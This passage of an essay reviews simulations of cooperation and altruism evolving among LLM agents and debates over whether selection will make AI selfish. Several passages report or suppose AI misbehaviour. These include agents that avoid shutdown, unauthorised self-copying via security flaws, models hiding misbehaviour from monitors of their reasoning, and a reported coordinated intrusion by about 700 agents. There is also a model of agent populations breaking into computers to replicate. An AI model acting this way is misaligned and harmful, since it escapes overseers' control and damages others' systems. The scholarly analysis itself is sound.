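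On average, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer over the generations, which in this game means that they gave more. All five GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations changed little on average. Between sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, the opening gift rose from 40 to 62 per cent for Claude and fell from 20 to 6 per cent for GPT-4o.

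Claude's populations succeeded in three of the five runs. In those three, agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a certain level of generosity at the start. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the three most generous populations would be the three successful ones one time in ten.

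When the only information donors had about a recipient's reputation was the recipient's own last gift, Claude's improvement was smaller and the gains in some Gemini runs disappeared. In another version, agents could punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude's populations hardly used this option but did better on average when it was available. Gemini's agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters, which made their populations poorer.

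Selection may have contributed to Claude's rise. In the most successful Claude run, it favoured more generous agents in six of ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. The Claude result is weak evidence, however, because if survival were random and each direction equally likely, at least six generations would favour generosity about 38 per cent of the time.

Biased rewriting fits the opposite trends at least as well as selection does. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes note this and propose a test that compares new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, but they did not run it or include a neutral control. Their agents also knew the rules and that the best half would survive, and they thought through their strategies step by step,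 so their reasoning could also explain the trends.

The experiment is not good evidence for altruism either. The 12 agents competed for six places, so a gift that brought nothing back made the giver poorer and a rival richer. Because partners were drawn at random from the same 12, relatedness was −1/11, so selection should remove unreturned generosity. If selection made Claude's agents more generous, giving must have earned them more from later donors before the final count, so it was not a sacrifice over their lifetimes. If biased rewriting made them more generous, some gifts may have been real sacrifices, but selection would have disfavoured them. Vallinder and Hughes did not measure whether generous agents would have ended up richer by giving less.

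### Newer models in a repeated game

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models on the prisoner's dilemma, repeating a 2025 experiment by Richard Willis and others. Because the game is different, the study cannot directly confirm or refute the donor-game results.

Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and a model from the same company turned them into code. Pairs of agents played matches of 1,000 rounds. Each agent inherited only an attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match. In populations of 12, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and the process continued until all agents had the same attitude.

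Zúñiga Bolívar did not run a neutral control, but its expected result can be worked out from theory. Attitudes do not mutate, so under random copying each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The table shows how often each attitude took over when all attitudes started with equal shares, using the plainest of the three prompt styles.

| Model | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral |
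|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 experiment) | 14% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 53% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 experiment) | 4% | 49% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Expected from random copying | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The main result of the 2025 experiment held for newer models. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral attitude was slightly ahead in the other two.

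Mistakes again favoured aggressive agents, which took over more often in all 12 combinations when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, aggressive agents took over in 12 to 65 per cent of runs without mistakes and 52 to 77 per cent with them. Random copying would give 67 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to tolerate mistakes better than its predecessor, but the difference could be due to chance.

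When all four models criticised and revised their own strategies, the gap between what aggressive and cooperative agents earned narrowed for each model. This matches another earlier finding.

The companies did not rank in the same order as in the donor game. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models in that game, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer ones. The change of game, as well as the change of model, may explain this. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did, but he warns against treating the company as the cause. Google's two models differed considerably, and because each company's model also wrote the code, differences in coding ability may have affected the results.

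Cooperation spread in this game because cooperative agents scored more points. With the plainest prompt, they scored more than aggressive agents did against every kind of opponent, for all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, cooperative agents averaged 1.89 points per round against an aggressive opponent, while aggressive agents averaged 1.00. Against a cooperative opponent, cooperative agents averaged 2.98 and aggressive agents 1.89. Giving up a point in one round therefore raised an agent's total over 1,000 rounds, so the agents that did this were not altruists.

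### Group size in populations of hundreds

One agent's help is harder to reciprocate when many agents share the benefit. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this in populations of 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant. Each user's setup had two heritable parts: the model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (Collective or Selfish).

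Each model first wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games and turned them into code. In the public goods game, the software doubled all contributions and shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a bonus if at least half the group contributed. In the common resource game, agents harvested a stock that regrew if they left enough of it. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

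In every generation, each agent played in at least four randomly formed groups. It then compared its total payoff with that of one random peer and either copied the peer's model and attitude or kept its own. If their payoffs were equal, it copied half the time, and the peer's largest possible lead raised this probability only to 73 per cent. The model and the attitude also each had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

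| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

(Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest.)

In groups of 64, Selfish agents dominated all three games and welfare was low. GPT's Selfish strategies were the most common in the public goods game (65 per cent of agents) and the collective risk game (80 per cent). Claude's Selfish strategies were the most common in the common resource game (38 per cent).

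Willis and colleagues did not include a run without selection, but their design makes the usual alternative explanations unlikely. No model rewrote a strategy or reasoned about the game once evolution had started. Random changes turned Collective agents into Selfish ones as often as the reverse, so random copying should leave about half the agents Collective on average. The much lower shares in large groups are therefore good evidence of selection. The same comparison suggests that small groups were less favourable to the Collective attitude than Willis and colleagues claim. It stayed common in the public goods game, but its 40 per cent share was still below the half expected from random copying.

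Changing the strength of selection had the expected effect. In groups of 64, the Collective share rose to between 23 and 36 per cent, closer to one half, when Willis and colleagues made copying less sensitive to payoffs, and fell to between 3 and 6 per cent when they made it more sensitive.

In the public goods game, an agent in a group of four that contributes 1 unit gets half a unit back, so it loses 0.5 in that round while the other three gain 1.5 between them. By Hamilton's rule, relatedness would have to exceed one third for unconditional contributions to spread. In a group of 64, the agent loses 0.97 and the other 63 gain 1.97 between them, so relatedness would have to exceed 0.49. Relatedness is about zero in randomly formed groups, which is too low in both cases.

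But many Collective strategies were conditional and contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round. In a group of four, one agent's contribution can keep the others contributing, so that the agent later recovers what it contributed. In a group of 64, it hardly affects what the others do. Part of the cooperation in small groups was therefore probably reciprocity. Willis and colleagues did not measure whether contributors lost payoff over all the games they played.

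They attribute the difference to group selection. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and these groups do very well. If half the population is Collective, an agent's three groupmates are all Collective one time in eight, while 63 groupmates almost never are. These chance groupings cannot explain the result by themselves, because random groups do not favour altruism when payoffs are additive. Conditional strategies can make payoffs non-additive. A group of four conditional cooperators can keep cooperating for most of the game, which creates synergy of the kind in van Veelen's example.

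Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, and no Collective share changed by more than 2 percentage points. They had thought that more games might weaken group selection, because lucky and unlucky groups average out over many games. One likely reason for the small effect is that the chance of copying a peer rose almost linearly with the peer's payoff lead. The spread of a setup then depends on its average payoff, which does not change with the number of games an agent plays.

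The attitude labels were also an imperfect guide to how cooperatively agents behaved. Under the strongest selection, only 12 per cent of agents in groups of four were Collective in the common resource game, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. By then 87 per cent of the agents used Gemini's Selfish strategies, which in small groups limited harvesting enough to preserve the stock.

### Moral dispositions in a hunter-gatherer world

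Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a small hunter-gatherer society in which agents could choose their partners and talk to them, unlike those of Willis and colleagues. They could also gather plants, hunt, share their health points, rob, fight and reproduce. Agents died when they ran out of health points or reached a maximum age, and they could reproduce once they were old and healthy enough. The simulation did not use a fitness score.

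The inherited trait was a moral disposition, described in each agent's instructions. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents also cared about relatives, reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Offspring inherited their parent's disposition without mutation, so biased rewriting could not affect the result. To check that the assigned disposition influenced behaviour, the researchers had another model guess each agent's disposition from its actions, and it was right 89 per cent of the time.

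Each run started with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible dispositions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
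| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first setting, kin-focused agents survived most often. They accepted help from universal agents and spent their own surplus on their families. Kin-focused agents also won most often when the researchers repeated this setting with two other models.

Hiding the dispositions made it harder for agents to judge one another, and universal agents then survived in all four runs. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped without having to judge anyone first, and other agents could not mistake their behaviour for selfishness.

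Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal agents lead whenever judging others is hard. Their counts do not support this for the setting where agents had one round of conversation per step instead of two, because reciprocal agents survived in three of those runs and universal agents in two. The conclusion therefore depends on the four runs with hidden dispositions. Universal agents survived in all four, and in eight of the 12 runs in the first and last settings combined. If those eight were spread at random over the 12, they would include all four hidden-disposition runs about one time in seven.

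Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, and selfish agents in only four. All types started with equal numbers, so if survival were random, each should survive equally often on average. The study had no neutral control, but the difference suggests that selection acted against the selfish type.

They attribute this to the advantages of cooperation. But they defined selfish agents as ones that don't care for their offspring, in a world where newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent. Selfish lineages may have died out because they neglected their young. A fairer comparison would include agents that feed their offspring but help nobody else and never work with others. Kin-focused agents come closest to this, and they did best when food was plentiful.

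It is also uncertain whether the universal agents were altruists. Giving health points to an agent that helps only its family looks like a sacrifice. But joint hunting makes success more likely and spreads the risk of injury, so helping with a hunt may benefit everyone involved. Zhou and colleagues recorded which types survived but did not test whether agents that helped had fewer offspring than they would have had without helping.

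### A market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did not measure altruism, because its agents had no way to help each other. Its method is still useful because it separates selection from both reasoning and biased rewriting.

Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software removed it, chose one of the five most profitable survivors, and had a model rewrite that survivor's prompt for the replacement.

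The agents had no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy. They received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan around the rules. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either.

The neutral control had no money. Each round, the software removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The text that the agents read did not have to change, because they had never known about the payments. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

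| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, agents in both markets lost money. At 37 per cent accuracy, an agent in the market with fines earned 100 units per round but paid an average of 315 in fines. In the token market, the average agent paid 309. Prompts that avoided these losses became more common. By the end, some prompts in the market with fines included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

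Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs and a correction for multiple tests, but it is too large to dismiss. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting model may have been somewhat biased towards longer, more careful prompts.

Comparing each market with the control changes the estimated effect of selection. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the control. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the control, so comparing only the first and last rounds would have understated the effect of selection. Both differences from the control were significant, as was the drop in token use. The rise in token use in the market with fines did not differ significantly from the control, so selection may not have caused it.

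The market with fines replaced about 19 agents per run, compared with 48 in the control, so rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy in that market. The 27-point difference may therefore understate what selection contributed. Turnover in the token market was almost the same as in the control.

Family trees provide further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This did not happen in any run of the neutral control.

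Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which did not penalise wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also removed the working that made answers correct. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits. Sharing and foraging were similarly linked in Waibel and colleagues' robots.

Correlated traits could mislead researchers studying altruism even if their experiment had a neutral control. Suppose the instructions that make agents write less also make them less willing to help. In a market where agents pay for tokens, selection would favour brevity, and helpfulness would decline faster than in the control. The researchers would correctly conclude that selection had reduced helpfulness, but helping itself might not have reduced the number of copies an agent left. To find out, they would have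 to change only an agent's tendency to help, keep the length of its answers the same and count its copies.

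## What the findings imply for AI systems in use

Pilgrim and colleagues built their simulated market because they considered warnings about harmful AI evolution "largely made in the abstract". In one of the most influential warnings, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, and that kin and group selection will direct any altruism they evolve towards other AIs instead of people.

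### The argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ in goals and abilities, new ones resemble the earlier ones that developers build on or imitate, and some spread more widely than others. He also claims that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his view, some developers may build altruistic agents, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

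In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they generally perform better and spread. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" more broadly than Hamilton did, to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others and whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, even a bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish, because its death protects relatives that carry the same information. For simplicity, he also calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards people. AI agents could therefore be very altruistic towards each other and still fit his prediction, as long as they weren't altruistic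 towards people.

Lewontin's conditions show that some traits will spread, but not which ones, so Hendrycks also needs evidence about what competition rewards. He points out that people could inspect the rules of the chess program Deep Blue, while later deep-learning systems perform better but are much harder to understand. This is a good example of developers giving up a safety property for performance, but it is evidence of selfishness only if the word covers any technology that spreads and leaves someone worse off. Hendrycks comes close to using the word that way when he calls an AI selfish for leaving people jobless, even if it has no awareness of them.

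The claim that natural selection tends to produce selfishness holds when agents interact at random, but simulated robots and Avida programs evolved altruism when enough of the help reached others with the same trait. Hendrycks accepts that such cases occur in nature, so his argument depends on whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems help people.

### Kin selection between AIs and people

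Hendrycks writes that kin selection "only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", and that this will not be true between humans and AIs. This reverses Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, which requires relatedness to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. His version would always be true for costly help between AIs and people, because their relatedness is about zero and the ratio is above zero. The correct rule still supports his conclusion, because kin selection cannot favour costly help when relatedness is zero.

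He next argues that kin selection will make AIs favour each other, because they will have far more kinship with one another than with people, who are more closely related to cows than to AIs. A more serious problem here is that he treats relatedness as overall similarity, while in Hamilton's rule only similarity in the trait for helping counts.

Suppose two rival models each run half the agents in a market, and only the first model tends to share computing time. If its agents share with AIs they meet at random, relatedness is zero and the tendency declines, even though all the recipients are AIs. If they share only with copies of their own model, relatedness is 1. Kin selection can therefore favour helping copies with the same trait, but not AIs in general, and it favours helping the rival model's agents no more than it favours helping people.

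Kin selection therefore does not favour AIs uniting against people. It could favour lineages that harm their competitors, as exploding Avida programs did, but those competitors would include other AIs.

### Group selection and reciprocity

Hendrycks also argues that group selection makes members of a group kind to each other and vicious towards other groups, as chimpanzees are. He expects AIs to see one another as members of their own group. He says groups that include people will lose to groups made up only of AIs, unless the people add something useful.

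Group selection works only if groups stay different from one another. In Goldsby and colleagues' Avida experiment, moving just 5 per cent of new programs between groups greatly reduced the division of labour. Similar mixing happens when companies buy the same models and copy each other's successful agents. The groups that compete today are mostly companies, which contain both people and AI agents, and the theory does not require people and machines to be in separate groups.

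If people stopped adding anything useful, companies without them might well outcompete those that employ them, because paying them would have become a waste of money. This would not require AI agents to sacrifice anything for each other.

Hendrycks's point about reciprocity is more secure. An AI system can gain from helping people only while they have something to offer in return. He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them. Once AI systems become far more capable, he expects them to keep reciprocating with each other but not with people.

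### Who does the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. But Boudry, a philosopher, thinks that AI development so far resembles dog breeding. He explains in an article for Human Progress that domesticated animals differ from feral ones because people control their reproduction. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not breeding from those that attack people. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry argues that even a highly competitive AI race is unlikely to make AIs selfish or hungry for power.

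In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues call this a breeder scenario, but they are more worried than Boudry that it could become an ecosystem scenario, beyond human control. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they warn that an AI system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports, "absolute and complete".

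Boudry replied in a letter to the same journal, *Domesticated, Not Feral* (2026), that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of Darwinian evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage in their breeder examples. He also denies that language models deceive people for the models' own benefit. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that once a model is in use, how well it deceives people has no effect on its future copying.

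Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make three main points:

- Breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with heritable differences.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies.

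They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected on behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He thinks the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people lose when a technology is restricted, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

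| | Who selects now | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | People, but under so much competitive pressure that he counts it as natural selection | AIs take over the development of new AIs |
| Boudry and Friederich | People, in the role of breeders | AIs reproduce without human supervision |
| Müller and colleagues | People in breeder scenarios | Systems copy themselves with heritable differences, so survival and copying do the selecting |

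The three positions are closer than their titles suggest. They share the views that people now make most of the choices and that uncontrolled self-copying is dangerous. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that he and Müller's group also agree that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. The main disagreements are about how soon control could fail and whether competing companies choose traits that are good for people.

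Customers' choices influence which models companies keep and develop further. As Hendrycks notes, a model can therefore spread by merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. This can happen even if the model has no desire to spread. Boudry therefore goes too far when he says that a deployed model's future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

The comparison with dogs also supports Hendrycks more than Boudry suggests. Boudry takes the fact that breeders have selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals as proof that the outcome depends on what breeders want. But an army or an unscrupulous company may want something quite different from a friendly assistant.

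The distinction between artificial and natural selection matters for altruism, because only a breeder can choose to reward sacrifice. Hendrycks sees little use in the distinction, because companies choose whatever keeps them competitive. His view is reasonable for questions about competitive pressure.

Evolution could also be harmful without favouring selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn about uncontrolled AI evolution, but Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. One such harm occurred in the simulated market, where agents became useless at arithmetic merely because short answers cost less.

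### Helping people is usually not a sacrifice

If developers copy the models that customers find most helpful, helping people increases the number of copies. The help is then mutual benefit, just as a friendly dog leaves more puppies when its breeder likes friendly dogs. Boudry's argument for domestication therefore supports the claim that AI systems will cooperate with people, not that they will be altruists.

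A clearer case of altruism would be an assistant that tells customers when a cheaper rival would serve them better. This advice benefits the customer and reduces how much the assistant is used. If customers trust the assistant more as a result and use it more in the long run, it has made no sacrifice. If they leave, selection by sales will remove the habit. Kin selection cannot preserve the habit, because the people who benefit do not carry the assistant's trait. It will last only if developers choose to keep it or a law requires it.

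An AI system could be altruistic towards its copies and indifferent to people, or very helpful to people without being altruistic, so evidence about its altruism is not evidence about its helpfulness to people, or vice versa.

### The conditions for altruism among deployed agents

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter about *Evolvable AI*, proposes checking five properties of any AI system in use: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether features such as prompts and memories persist in them, how these features come to vary, what selects among the variants, and what parts of the outside world the system can reach. These properties help show whether a system can evolve. Predicting whether it will evolve altruism also requires knowing which agents compete with each other and who receives their help.

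| Condition | Language-model agents in use today |
|---|---|
| What people or programs copy | The model's parameters, often together with a prompt, stored memories and tools |
| How faithful the copies are | Parameters and stored text copy exactly unless someone changes them, but a newly trained model may behave quite differently from its predecessor |
| What varies | Prompts, memories and tools vary between agents running the same model, and parameters vary between models |
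| Who competes | Models compete for customers and computing power, and prompts compete when a company keeps the ones that work best |
| Who receives help | Whichever agents or people the operator connects, which may include copies of the same model |

A running copy of a model usually has no offspring to give up, because a company that needs more copies normally starts them from the stored parameters, not from the copy that has just done the best work. A copy that gives its computing time to another, or shuts itself down to free memory, therefore loses no descendants. Since the cost *c* is zero, this behaviour is not altruism. The copy is more like a skin cell that dies as part of a healthy body than an Avida program that destroys itself and so makes no more copies.

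Helping puts an agent at a real disadvantage if a company copies the prompts or memories of agents that perform well individually. Suppose ten agents run the same model, and half have prompts that tell them to help the others finish their work. Each month the company keeps the prompts with the best individual results and discards the rest. Helping then lowers an agent's chance of staying in use and raises its rivals' chances. In a group of ten, relatedness is −1/9, so selection removes the helpful prompts even though all ten agents have the same parameters.

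The company could instead put the two kinds of prompt in separate teams and compare individual results across both teams. Relatedness would then be 1, and helpful prompts would spread whenever the recipients gain more than the helper loses. If the company compared the teams' total results and copied the better team, helping would no longer be a sacrifice. Changing how the teams are staffed or assessed could therefore determine which prompts spread, even if the model stays the same.

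Relatedness is harder to predict when agents copy code from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an evolving language model might identify what it needs to replicate and then add suitable code from elsewhere, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Common ancestry would then be a poor guide to which agents carry a helpful trait, as it was in Clune and colleagues' Avida populations.

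### A population threshold for collaborating agents

Collaboration can make a population of agents grow even without selection for helpfulness. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers and use them to start more agents. If all *N* agents work together on each attempt, the population changes over the time one attempt takes by

*N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*)

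Here *p*(*N*) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of agents that each existing agent adds after a success, and *μ* is the fraction of agents lost in that time, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

When agents work alone, each one's chance of success doesn't depend on population size, so growth depends only on how capable the individual agents are. When they collaborate, agents in a larger population are more likely to succeed. This can produce what ecologists call a strong Allee effect, in which the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it.

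Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching deeper solves more cases, but each further level multiplies the work. They also assume that a population's useful work grows as a power of its size. As a result, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion.

Suppose that 100 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, and each doubling of their number cuts the chance of failure by 6.7 per cent of its previous value. If *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.1, an attempt must succeed more than 20 per cent of the time for the population to grow.

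| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | −5 |
| 325 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 28.5% | +43 |

The agents are equally capable in all three rows, so testing a small group could miss a danger that appears only in a large one. Crawley and Tanaka recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how their collective ability to break into computers changes.

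The model doesn't show that selection favours collaborators, because Crawley and Tanaka keep the mix of agent types fixed as the population grows. After a joint success, the population expands in proportion to its size, however much each agent contributed. If idle agents shared equally in this expansion, and contributing carried even a small disadvantage, such as a higher risk of detection, idle agents would gradually replace collaborators, even while collaboration was making the population grow.

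Two other assumptions in the model favour unlimited growth. The first is that computing power never runs short. The second is that large populations lose the same fraction of their agents as small ones, although large populations may be easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion and further experiments, not as a source of precise predictions.

### When people reward helpful AI

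*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes selection between different types of AI. In their model, an "aligned" AI instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" one spends all of them on creating more instances. Each lineage inherits a probability of acting in the aligned way. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting about three months to a year.

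People can respond by rewarding instances or by restoring them after a failure. They do this with probability *s* for an aligned instance and 1 − *s* for a self-directed one. The difference between the two, *r* = 2*s* − 1, measures how accurately people target their support. If people reward instances in normal times with a share *B* of an instance's usual output, selection makes all instances aligned when

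*rB* ≥ *c*

Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. The two are similar only in form, because the benefit comes back from people and not from carriers of the trait. When the condition holds, an aligned instance leaves at least as many copies as a self-directed one, both in normal times and after a failure, so its help is not altruism.

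Their more surprising result is that selection can favour some alignment even when people give no rewards in normal times. In each generation, there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that affects every instance at once. Instances then need restoring, and people restore mostly the aligned ones. The best share of aligned behaviour for a lineage's long-run growth is

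*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it exceeds 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The second reflects support that mistakenly goes to self-directed instances. In the third, *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. For a shock probability of 0.1 and a cost of 0.3, the formula gives:

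| Targeting accuracy *s* | Ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

If targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, as in the first row, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies in normal times and none after a shock, while an aligned instance leaves 1.05 and 1 respectively. The self-directed instance averages 1.35 copies and the aligned one 1.045. Yet a fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. A lineage with one-third aligned behaviour grows in the long run by about 17 per cent per generation, compared with about 4.5 per cent for a fully aligned lineage.

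Whether this help is altruism depends on how fitness is measured. If fitness is the expected number of copies, the aligned instance is an altruist, because it gives up copies on average to benefit people. Over many generations, however, its help protects its lineage, which survives only because people help in return when the lineage needs it.

The insurance works only if some instances act in the aligned way while others don't. Lo and Zhao assume that instances choose independently, but copies of one model may well make the same choice in the same situation. If they always did, selection would generally favour either a lineage that always helped or one that never did.

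The support from people can also disappear. A growing AI population may spread people's limited capacity for restoration too thinly, or AI lineages may become better at restoring themselves. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave the checking to others. Even if some alignment remains, it may be too little for people to survive. This last result depends on self-directed AI activity reducing human population growth, which Lo and Zhao assume and do not test in their model.

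Lo and Zhao's analysis of human control bears on the dispute between Boudry and Müller's group. If people judge AI systems imperfectly, strong penalties for self-directed behaviour can favour systems that merely appear aligned or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Domestication is therefore less reassuring when the people selecting AI systems can judge them only by their visible behaviour. In the model, alignment that depends on control also erodes after the control ends, unless people continue to reward it.

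### No measured case in deployed systems

None of these works reports a deployed AI system in which anyone has measured both the inheritance of a helping trait and its effect on how often agents are copied. Müller and colleagues write that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Teamwork among AI agents is not enough to show that selection has favoured altruism. Lo and Zhao recount a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents created a message board where they shared security flaws and coordinated their attacks. Neither account shows that the agents that helped gave up any copies of themselves, or that helpful agents later became more common because of this cooperation. The agents may have learned to work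 together in training, or may have shared information because it helped with their own tasks.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and other parts of high-impact AI systems. These records would show which variants people or programs had copied, but researchers would still have to measure how much each variant helped others and how much it lost by helping.
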